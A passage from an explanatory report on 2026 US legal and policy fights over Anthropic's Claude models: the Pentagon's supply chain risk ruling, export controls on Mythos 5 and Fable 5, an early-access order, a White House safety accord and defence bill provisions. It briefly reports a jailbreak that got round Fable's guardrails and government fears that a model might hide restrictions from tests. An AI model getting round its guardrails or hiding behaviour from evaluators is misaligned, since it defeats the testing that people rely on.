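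Deferring to the department is harder to defend because it had dropped one of its main factual claims. In March it said that Anthropic held an "operational veto" over Claude even after delivery. By May its lawyers said the "true concern" was that Anthropic might secretly build limits into a future version before delivery, and that the department's tests might miss them. Courts normally judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time, and Anthropic argued that this retreat alone made the designation unlawful. The majority thought Anthropic's role in training and updating the model was enough to support the designation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

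An agency that gives several independent reasons for a decision can sometimes win even if a court rejects one of them. But courts justify deferring to the government partly on the ground that it knows more than they do, and these officials had been wrong about a basic fact that their supplier could easily have corrected. Judges do sometimes examine security claims more closely. In 2021, a federal judge in Washington blocked the Pentagon from listing Xiaomi, a phone maker, as a Chinese military company because the evidence was weak, and the Pentagon soon gave up the effort.

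The majority also accepted that no less intrusive measure was available. The obvious alternative was for the department to stop buying Claude, but contractors could still have used it to build something for the military, so the wider exclusion served a purpose. The department might have been able to deal with contractors one contract at a time, however, and Lin had found no discussion of alternatives in the record.

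### Notice after the decision

The department notified Anthropic on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation. The majority treated the failure to follow FASCSA's advance notice procedure as harmless because hearing from Anthropic earlier "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. It rejected the constitutional claim, saying that the department had promptly explained itself and then given the company a fair chance to object.

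Anthropic replied in its petition that the ruling conflicts with the circuit's precedents on due process. The D.C. Circuit has been stricter with the government in other security cases. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), it held that a Chinese-owned company ordered to give up wind farms near a Navy site should first have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it. Its August 2026 decision about Hesai, on which Lin relied, also required advance notice. It would be strange if an American company that the Pentagon had cleared for top-secret work had a weaker right to notice than either of those companies.

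The department's conduct somewhat supports the majority's view that earlier notice would have made no difference. It kept the designation after reconsidering it, even though it had by then stopped defending the claim about the operational veto. But by June officials had been defending their decision in two courts for nearly three months, and reversing it would have been embarrassing. A supplier is much more likely to change an official's mind before the official announces a decision. If courts excuse missing notice whenever they think the agency would not have listened, agencies that are unwilling to listen will have less reason to give notice.

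### Speech or contract

The majority agreed with Lin that Anthropic's advocacy about AI was protected speech and that the exclusion was serious enough to count as retaliation if the speech had caused it. But it disagreed with her about what had caused the exclusion.

Katsas relied on the timeline, as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the department still gave it a contract worth up to $200 million. In January 2026 Amodei published a long article calling for safeguards on AI weapons, and the department kept negotiating. It acted only after he refused the "all lawful uses" clause. Hegseth's post had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric." Katsas wrote that such language is seldom a sound basis for judging whether an executive action is lawful, and he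 read the post as mainly about the contract.

The timeline is good evidence that officials did not exclude Anthropic for its general views on AI. It is much weaker evidence that they did not punish the company for criticising the department in public, because Amodei announced his refusal publicly only days after the threat of designation. Lin had relied on the complaint about the press in Michael's memo. In its petition, Anthropic accused the majority of ignoring "straightforward evidence" of retaliation. Henderson did not reach the issue because she had already found that the statute did not authorise the designation.

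### What Anthropic can change in Claude, and when

The first safeguard the D.C. Circuit described was training. Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a document of general principles such as balancing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy and political freedom.

Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. As Ramasamy had told Lin, the installed model does not change by itself. So if Claude refuses a request on a classified system, nobody at Anthropic has intervened.

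| Question | Government's position | Anthropic's position | Status by the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can Anthropic alter or disable Claude after installation? | Yes, in March | No | The government had dropped the claim |
| Does training make Claude refuse some tasks? | Yes | Yes | Agreed |
| Might Anthropic hide limits in a new version? | Yes, and tests might miss them | No, the theory is factually wrong | Disputed |
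| Had Claude refused government requests? | Yes, which showed a risk | It later resolved the problems | Disputed mainly in its importance |

The government also sent the court a letter on 12 May, a week before oral argument, correcting some statements in its brief and in a declaration.

Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department could worry that a defence system would "fail to engage". Yet Lin had recounted that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the military. Both statements could be true, because Anthropic could not watch or block particular uses but might have trained a later model to refuse them. That does not establish that the version already on the department's systems would refuse, which the department could have investigated by testing it. The disagreement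 over the overseas operation was also about what the contract allowed, not about Claude failing during the operation.

### Whether a technical adviser would have changed the result

A neutral technical adviser to the judges probably would not have changed the result. The government had already dropped its mistaken claim about control after installation, which an adviser could most easily have corrected. An adviser would also have confirmed the fact the majority relied on most, that Anthropic's training affects what Claude will refuse to do.

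On the disputed points, an expert adviser might have helped the government. Katsas and Rao suggested at the argument that AI's unpredictability and the department's distrust of the supplier were sufficient grounds, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). An honest adviser would have had to agree that AI models are hard to predict and that tests can't rule out every hidden behaviour.

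The same expert could have pointed out that this is also true of other companies' models. In California, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box model. Anthropic differed from other suppliers because it had refused a contract term, and whether that makes a supplier untrustworthy is mostly not a technical question. An adviser could also have proposed tests of the version the department was using. But the judges were reviewing a decision on the existing record, and a fear can still be reasonable despite considerable evidence that it is exaggerated.

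The judges also had some technical advice. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, and Anthropic submitted sworn statements, including one by Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. Henderson reached the opposite result from her colleagues because she read the statute differently, not because she had more technical knowledge.

The best time for experts to check the department's technical claims was before 3 March, inside the department. FASCSA requires a recommendation from the chief information officer and a reply from the supplier, which knows the product best. If the department had asked Anthropic whether it could shut Claude down remotely, the department could have dropped that claim before Hegseth made his decision. The majority made this early check easier to skip by treating the lack of notice as harmless.

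### The effect on contractors

The ruling allows the department to keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it. According to Mondaq, the department's deadline for ending all activities involving Anthropic was 30 September, five days after the ruling.

The exclusion is narrower than the ban Hegseth announced in February. Contractors have to act only when a contracting officer instructs them in writing, and they may not have to stop using Claude for unrelated commercial work. But a cautious contractor may find it simpler to drop Claude altogether than to prove that it kept that work separate.

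The majority's reading could matter more for other companies. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that this reading could turn FASCSA into a tool against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what an agency wants to do. Every frontier AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, so a civilian agency could try to use the same power in its own contract dispute with one of them, though it would still have to claim a national security reason.

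### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges to reconsider their decision or, if they declined, all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a statute about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". It also challenged the rulings on notice, due process and retaliation.

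Catholic theologians and former national security officials, including Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, filed briefs supporting Anthropic (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A think tank aligned with Trump supported the department, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

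The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). This position seems weaker than the opposing one, because every federal agency can use FASCSA and the ruling defines the statute's central term. Even so, courts often let significant panel decisions stand. By late November the D.C. Circuit had not announced a decision on the request.

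In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts that the full court will probably rehear the case. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that had sided with the executive. En banc rehearings are rare, but these cases show that the court's judges are sometimes willing to overrule their colleagues in politically charged disputes about executive power.

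However, three cases are not enough to estimate how likely a rehearing is without knowing how often the full court refused requests to reconsider rulings for the executive. Three successes in six attempts would be an impressive record, but three in sixty would suggest that Anthropic will probably fail. The court's membership has also changed since 2018, and judges may be more cautious in a dispute about military technology than in one about access to documents. Henderson's dissent probably improves Anthropic's chances, but it is hard to say by how much.

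A rehearing would not by itself lift the designation, because no court has suspended it. Anthropic would have to ask for a stay again or wait for another ruling, while the department continued to move its work to other suppliers.

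## Export controls, early access and the White House accord

Anthropic got rulings on its two supply chain risk designations because it sued over them. In June 2026, while both lawsuits were pending, the Commerce Department restricted the company's newest models so tightly that every customer lost access, and Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. The executive also arranged early access to unreleased models that year, and in September six companies signed a safety accord at the White House. Both measures depend on the companies' consent, and companies that consent seldom ask a judge to intervene.

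### Eighteen days without Mythos and Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Harris and Cho recount in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the company gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers and offered Fable 5 to the public. The two differ mainly in their guardrails, the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests.

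On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Fortune (2026). The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that day, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, which was testing the models, also lost access.

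The Commerce Department published neither the letter nor its reasons. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's guardrails that gave users the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. It said the technique consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, and that this found only minor flaws that were already public.

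Outsiders could not tell who was right. Harris and Cho cite a December 2025 report in which the UK institute found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. That finding supports Anthropic's claim that Fable was not unusual. But guardrails were the main difference between Fable and Mythos, so a way around them mattered more than it would have in a weaker model. The newsletter Nonzero called Trump's use of export controls legally dubious but thought the suspension might be sensible, mainly because someone might use an unguarded Fable to make a new biological weapon.

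On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos, while Fable remained offline. On 30 June he withdrew all the controls. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* describes a letter in which he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on standards and releases. The agreement covered future models as well as the two that had been under control. According to Nonzero, the company's written assurances were still unpublished in early July.

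### Doubts about the legal basis

Lutnick had sent an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that a particular export needs a licence. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), but it had never used one to cut off all foreigners worldwide.

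The letter to Anthropic relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

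Mayer Brown, a law firm, raised several doubts. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Most customers also never receive the model, but send it requests over the internet. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the department said that remote access to cloud software is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill now before Congress, would give the department power over such access. The firm infers that Congress would have to grant that power before the department could use it.

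The pending bill is weak evidence that the department lacks this power, since legislators sometimes write bills to confirm a power that an agency already has. The department's own opinions are stronger evidence, because companies have relied on them for more than a decade. Mayer Brown accepts that the fear of foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, but it found no precedent for responding to a threat from particular countries with a licence requirement that applied equally to Canadians.

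Most of these questions are the kind that judges handle well. For example, whether logging in to a remote computer counts as an export depends on the wording of a statute and a regulation, much as the tariff case did.

### Why no judge ruled on the controls

Legion LegalTech, one of Anthropic's customers, sued the US government. The Californian company makes software for lawyers, and its developers in Canada had immediately lost access to Fable. It said in its complaint of 23 June that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained after the fact", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind the 2025 tariffs, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

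Legion sued on day 11 of the controls, a week before Lutnick lifted them on 30 June, and said it would ask for a preliminary injunction. The local rules of the federal court in Washington normally give the government seven days to answer such a request. Even if Legion had made the request on the day it sued, the answer would not have been due until 30 June.

Anthropic could have started earlier, but it would have gained little. Judge Lin took 17 days from the filing of the California case to her injunction. At that speed, a suit filed on 12 June would have produced an injunction on 29 June, one day before the controls ended. A judge can sometimes issue a temporary restraining order within hours, but few would lift a national security control that quickly, with almost no evidence about a model that might help people break into hospitals and banks.

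A court challenge to a longer restriction would have faced a different obstacle. Congress exempted the Commerce Department's actions under ECRA from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that allow judicial review. A challenger therefore cannot make the usual arguments that the agency ignored evidence or explained its decision badly, but can still claim that the department violated the Constitution or acted *ultra vires*, meaning entirely outside its legal powers.

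Ultra vires claims rarely succeed, and in 2025 the Supreme Court compared them to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, brought one after the department put it on a trade blacklist over alleged forced labour. It argued that ECRA does not allow listings for human rights reasons. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit refused it an injunction because the company had not shown a clear violation of a specific statutory command.

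This could have defeated Legion's best argument. Under ordinary review, a judge who thought that remote access probably isn't an export would have ruled for Legion. Under the stricter test, the same judge could think the department had misread the statute but still rule for the government because the error was not plain enough.

Anthropic itself had better constitutional claims. It could have argued that the department gave it no notice, or that officials were retaliating again. Just Security noted that some observers suspected the government of singling the company out after its dispute with the Pentagon. The evidence for retaliation seems weaker here than in the California case. Amazon's report gave officials a separate reason to act, and two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to hold back its new model, GPT-5.6. The government treated Anthropic more strictly, though, by giving it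 an order rather than a request.

The lawsuit did not have to end when the controls did. Courts make an exception to mootness for disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The measure must be too short-lived for the courts to finish reviewing it, and the same plaintiff must reasonably expect to face it again. In *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court treated anything under two years as too short for full review, so controls that lasted 18 days would easily meet the first condition.

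Legion would have had more trouble showing that repetition was likely. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reported that its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, wondered what would stop the government from doing the same to another company such as OpenAI. But a judge would have wanted evidence that Legion itself was likely to lose access again, and Anthropic's promise to coordinate future releases made a second order less likely.

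A related rule, which might have helped more, requires a defendant that stops the disputed conduct after being sued to show that it cannot reasonably be expected to start again. The Supreme Court held the government to this standard in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). The FBI had taken Fikre off the No Fly List while his case was pending, and the government promised not to put him back on the list based on what it then knew. The Court unanimously found that promise insufficient.

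Neither rule helps a plaintiff that no longer wants to sue. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had withdrawn its claims. Legion had its tools back, and a small company gains little from paying lawyers to establish a precedent. Anthropic never joined the case. Asked about it, the company told reporters it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. Anthropic had filed papers on 1 June for a stock market listing, so it had good reason to prefer a quick settlement to a third lawsuit.

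### The early-access order of 2 June

Ten days before he restricted Mythos and Fable, the government had chosen a gentler method for the same problem. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after postponing an earlier ceremony because he feared that a similar policy would dull America's technological edge, according to Newsday (2026). A draft had called for 90 days of early access, as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported. The final text, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows up to 30. It gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

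1. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get it next.

Participation is formally voluntary. Trump specified that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. He also included a standard clause that the order creates no enforceable rights against the government, so a developer could not sue, for instance, merely because officials had kept a model for 40 days.

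The security case for early access is strong. Frazier (2026), in *The End of the AI Binary*, cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute showing that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 can help even an unsophisticated attacker carry out extensive cyberattacks. Private owners hold 50% to 85% of America's critical infrastructure, depending on the sector, and many run old systems that nobody can update any longer. Anthropic and OpenAI had already decided to withhold their most dangerous tools from the general public. If defenders get a model a month before attackers do, they can use it to find and fix some of their own weaknesses.

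The process may still miss a dangerous model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a major developer might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It adds that federal systems holding sensitive details about many companies' models would attract hackers.

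Secrecy has drawn more criticism. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework that agencies had drawn up. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts, but wanted to see the standards and the structure of the review. They also warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers.

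Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer could otherwise train its model to pass and an attacker could learn what to try. These reasons don't justify hiding who makes the decision, how long it may take or how a developer can object. *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026), an essay in the conservative outlet The Blaze, objects that the order moves such judgments from a standards agency with an open culture to the security services.

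The administration's access is also a danger in itself. Nonzero observed that during the June controls, the administration had Mythos while the public had neither model. A president in that position could use the most powerful AI against political opponents and keep it from everyone who might expose or resist such use. The newsletter found no evidence that Trump had done so.

### Whether the order needs a statute

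Frazier argued on 12 May, three weeks before the order, that the president had no legal basis for vetting models before release. He said the Defense Production Act was not written for that purpose and that Congress, which had held many hearings on AI since 2022, had chosen not to create such a system. He placed presidential vetting in the weakest of Justice Jackson's three categories of presidential power, where a president acts against the will of Congress.

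That classification seems too harsh. Congress had rejected the power Truman wanted in the steel case, but it has mostly failed to act on AI vetting, which fits Jackson's uncertain middle category better. Trump also didn't claim a power to compel anyone. He cited only his general authority under the Constitution and laws, and an agency hardly needs a special statute to accept something a company offers. The Commerce Department's testing centre had already announced voluntary early-access agreements with several developers on 5 May, according to EY (2026).

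This defence works only if companies can refuse, and the events of June gave them reason to doubt that they could. On 26 June OpenAI announced that it was releasing GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and had shared their names with the government. The newsletter Transformer, quoted by Nonzero, called this the clearest sign yet that the United States had a licensing regime for frontier models. OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

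Companies that sell to the government have further reasons to cooperate. TechTarget doubts that participation will be voluntary in practice for vendors with federal contracts or bids. On 5 June, Trump also directed the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. A developer that refuses early access may therefore be refusing an important customer. After 12 June, every developer also knew that the Commerce Department could take a model off the market in a day, whether or not a court would later approve.

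### The accord of 29 September

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence takes its name from the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories: Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign. Amodei signed four days after the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic.

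The accord is one page long. Each company undertakes to have:

- internal controls that monitor its models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking other systems unintentionally;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of its board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

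Outside audits would be a real improvement on companies assessing themselves. But the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can choose its auditor and largely decide what the auditor examines. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which may eventually limit that freedom.

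Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. A court enforces a promise when a statute requires it or when the promise is part of a contract. No statute requires the companies to keep this one. Parties to a contract must intend to be legally bound, agree on reasonably definite terms and exchange something of value. The companies signed a voluntary commitment, its terms are so vague that a judge could hardly tell when a company had failed to "empower" a team, and the reported terms commit the government to nothing in return.

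The accord could still have some indirect legal effect. If a company falsely told customers that it had independent audits, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat the claim as a deceptive practice, as it has done with companies that broke their own privacy policies. Investors might sue over similar statements. Such cases would punish a company for lying about its audits, but not for hiring a lenient auditor and disclosing it.

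The executive is responsible for overseeing the accord. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", a group of senior officials. Clayton said on 16 October that its first meeting had set out "a protocol and path" for implementing the commitments, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

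The Super Intelligence Force's membership is awkward for Anthropic. Emil Michael, who wrote the memo behind the company's designation, is one of three vice chairs, and Hegseth is a member, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Another vice chair, Andrew Ferguson, heads the FTC, the agency best placed to punish false claims about compliance. The group plans to consider whether AI companies should be legally required to report security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards, which would give the government a rule it could enforce.

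In early December the companies met officials again and undertook to have internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the year. They want the independent committee that will judge compliance to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report. The companies would face no legal penalty for missing these dates. A defender of the one-page accord could fairly answer that a statute would have taken far longer to write, and that Congress can turn whatever works into law.

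### When pressure becomes unlawful coercion

Officials may persuade, criticise and bargain with companies, but the First Amendment forbids them to suppress speech by threatening the people who carry it, even without issuing an order. The Supreme Court established this in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young readers. It could not punish anyone itself, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited to ask what they had done about the lists. The distributors withdrew the books, and the Court treated the commission's pressure as censorship.

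The Court applied the principle to financial regulation in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). After a school shooting, Maria Vullo, the head of New York's financial regulator, urged banks and insurers to reconsider their links with the gun lobby. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that she also privately told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing its unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The justices held unanimously that this conduct, if true, violated the First Amendment.

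A court in such a case asks whether a reasonable person would have understood the official to be threatening adverse government action to punish or suppress speech. It considers the official's words and tone, her power over the company, whether the company took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences. Despite the NRA's victory, an appeals court found in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

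On this test, the pressure on OpenAI is hard to judge. The government had power over the company and had used similar power against a competitor two weeks earlier. Nobody outside knows how officials worded the request or whether they mentioned the alternative. Even a clear threat might not have violated the rule in *Vullo*, which concerns attempts to suppress speech. Officials said they were worried about hacking, and courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects the release of an AI model. OpenAI would have had a stronger First Amendment claim if officials had tied the request to the company's public criticism of government policy, as Michael's memo did with Anthropic.

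The accord looks more like genuine agreement. Five of its six signatories had no known dispute with the government comparable to Anthropic's, and other companies sent executives to the meeting but did not sign. If officials had hinted to a company that its contracts depended on signing, the company might have a legal claim, but it would have to be willing to sue an executive branch that buys its products and can restrict their export.

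### People outside the agreement

Someone other than the company may therefore have to sue, which is possible when the government's action clearly injures an outsider. In *Vullo*, the NRA sued over threats that Vullo had allegedly made to insurers. Legion was in a similar position in June because the order covered its Canadian developers by nationality, and they could not work without the model.

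It is much harder to prove that official pressure caused a company's action when the company had its own reasons to act. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued over the Biden administration's pressure on platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they could not show that officials had caused particular removals or were likely to cause more. The platforms had started removing such posts under their own policies before much of the pressure began, and had continued to use their own judgment. The Court did not decide whether the pressure violated the First Amendment.

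A customer whom OpenAI left out of the first release of GPT-5.6 would face this problem. OpenAI shared its list of partners with the government, but it might have chosen a small group anyway, as Anthropic had done with Mythos. The customer would need the messages between OpenAI and the officials to prove that it lost access because of the government, and it would normally get those only after persuading a judge that it had standing. A small developer that suffers because it never saw the early-access framework would also struggle to show that the secrecy caused its losses.

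The Freedom of Information Act gives outsiders one type of lawsuit that requires no such proof. Anyone can ask a federal agency for records, and a refusal is enough of an injury to sue over. The Attorney General's letters about TikTok became public through that law. A request for the early-access framework or for Anthropic's assurances would run into exemptions for classified and confidential business information, and a judge may take years to decide whether they apply.

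## How Congress responded in 2026

After President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth announced their bans on Anthropic on 27 February, some members of Congress asked the executive for information and others drafted new rules. The rules furthest along are in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2027, which Congress had not passed by 4 December, more than nine months after the announcements.

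| Date in 2026 | Days since 27 February | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June | 101 | Two senior Democratic senators introduce a bill on military AI |
| 10 June | 103 | The Senate Armed Services Committee approves an NDAA that includes much of it |
| 14 July | 137 | The Senate votes on taking up the NDAA, and the motion fails |
| 22 July | 145 | The House passes its own version |
| 4 December | 280 | Negotiators have yet to release a final text |

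### The Senate committee's rules on military AI

By early June, several members of Congress, mainly Democrats, had introduced bills on military AI and autonomous weapons. The committee chose the bill by Jack Reed, its senior Democrat, and Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee. The committee's Republican majority accepted the bill's language into the draft NDAA within two days, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

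Under the committee's text, commanders must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. The department would have to make sure that:

- people can supervise a system, intervene, and take manual control or shut it down;
- those people get adequate monitoring data;
- the system keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets;
- it operates within international law, the law of armed conflict and the department's own policy.

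The department would also keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. AI could never decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but the committee did not adopt a proposal to also keep it out of nuclear targeting.

The committee accepted lethal autonomous weapons, which Anthropic had objected to, and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill's main standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", comes from an existing Pentagon directive. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites an analyst at the Congressional Research Service who explains that the standard does not require a person to control the weapon by hand. Someone might assess the situation and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates on its own.

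Writing the standard into a statute would still matter, because a Secretary can rewrite a directive without asking Congress. But someone also has to do the testing, and the committee gave that job to the Pentagon's operational test office. The department's own budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

Anthropic's other exception, for mass surveillance of Americans, fared worse. The Arms Control Association found the committee's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills. One possible reason is that the Judiciary and Intelligence committees handle most surveillance law, so detailed rules in a defence bill would have intruded on their work.

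The Senate bill also has sections on supply chain risk. In the text of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) on Bill Sponsor, Section 812 has the same title as Section 3252, the statute in Anthropic's California case, and presumably amends it. Another section would create an office to coordinate the department's work on these risks. None of the section titles mentions FASCSA, the broader statute behind the designation that is still in force. Narrowing Section 3252 would do little to help Anthropic, because Judge Lin has already ruled in its favour on that statute.

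### Limits on government ownership stakes

The committee also addressed the government's power as a shareholder, which no court had examined in the Anthropic cases. In 2025 the administration began taking shares in companies it considered strategic, including the chip maker Intel and the rare earth producer MP Materials. A government that owns part of a company can influence it without issuing an order that anyone could challenge.

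*NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026) reports that the committee wanted limits on direct investments, an oversight board and required briefings. The bill has sections on reviewing ownership and notifying Congress of investments. It would also authorise the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital to buy shares, giving the department a firmer legal basis for investing along with more scrutiny. These sections are not specifically about AI, but they could matter if the department ever invested in a frontier AI company.

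### The House bill and the final negotiations

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the FY2027 NDAA by 44 votes to 12 in early June after debating it for 14 hours, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Armed Services Committee advances $1.15 trillion NDAA after 14 hour debate* (2026). Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, finds that both chambers were trying to check the Pentagon but that the House was friendlier to industry. The AI items in one package of the committee's amendments include requests for reports on a planned defence AI institute and on how the Pentagon gathers employees' views when it deploys AI.

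The Senate committee relied more on reporting requirements and on limits on officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Two sections of its bill restrict travel money for the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Emil Michael, who wrote the memo behind Anthropic's designation, holds that post, though the sections' titles don't connect them with that dispute. Still, restricting travel money is useful to a committee because it can do so without going to court.

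Both bills ran into trouble for reasons unrelated to AI. In June, the House Armed Services Committee's Democrats praised the committee's "strong bipartisan work" in their *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary*. In July, most House Democrats voted against the bill, which passed by only 216 votes to 212. They objected to Trump's war in Iran, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). House Republicans had also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, a disputed voter identification measure, to the bill before sending it to the Senate.

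Democrats had already blocked the Senate's bill over the war. The majority leader needed 60 votes to move towards debating it and got 50, with 46 against. The Senate still had not taken it up on 1 September, according to Legis1.

By November, leaders of both chambers were settling the final text in private. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Senator Tim Kaine expected them to resolve it together with military spending. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reported on 2 December that the leaders were considering combining the NDAA with a government funding bill to help both pass.

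On 3 December negotiators got the last approval they needed to add three bills on chip exports to China, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar the sale of Nvidia's more advanced chips to China for at least 18 months. People familiar with the talks expected the full text within days, but until then the public could not know whether the Senate's rules on autonomous weapons had survived. In October the Center for American Progress was still asking Congress to include strong rules on these weapons, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

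The Pentagon meanwhile went ahead with plans for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, publishing a memo with milestones on 3 December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The memo calls for plans by early January for naming a leader, whom Trump would then nominate. The Senate bill would create a similar command, but the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee had signalled doubts.

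### Why AI rules end up in the defence bill

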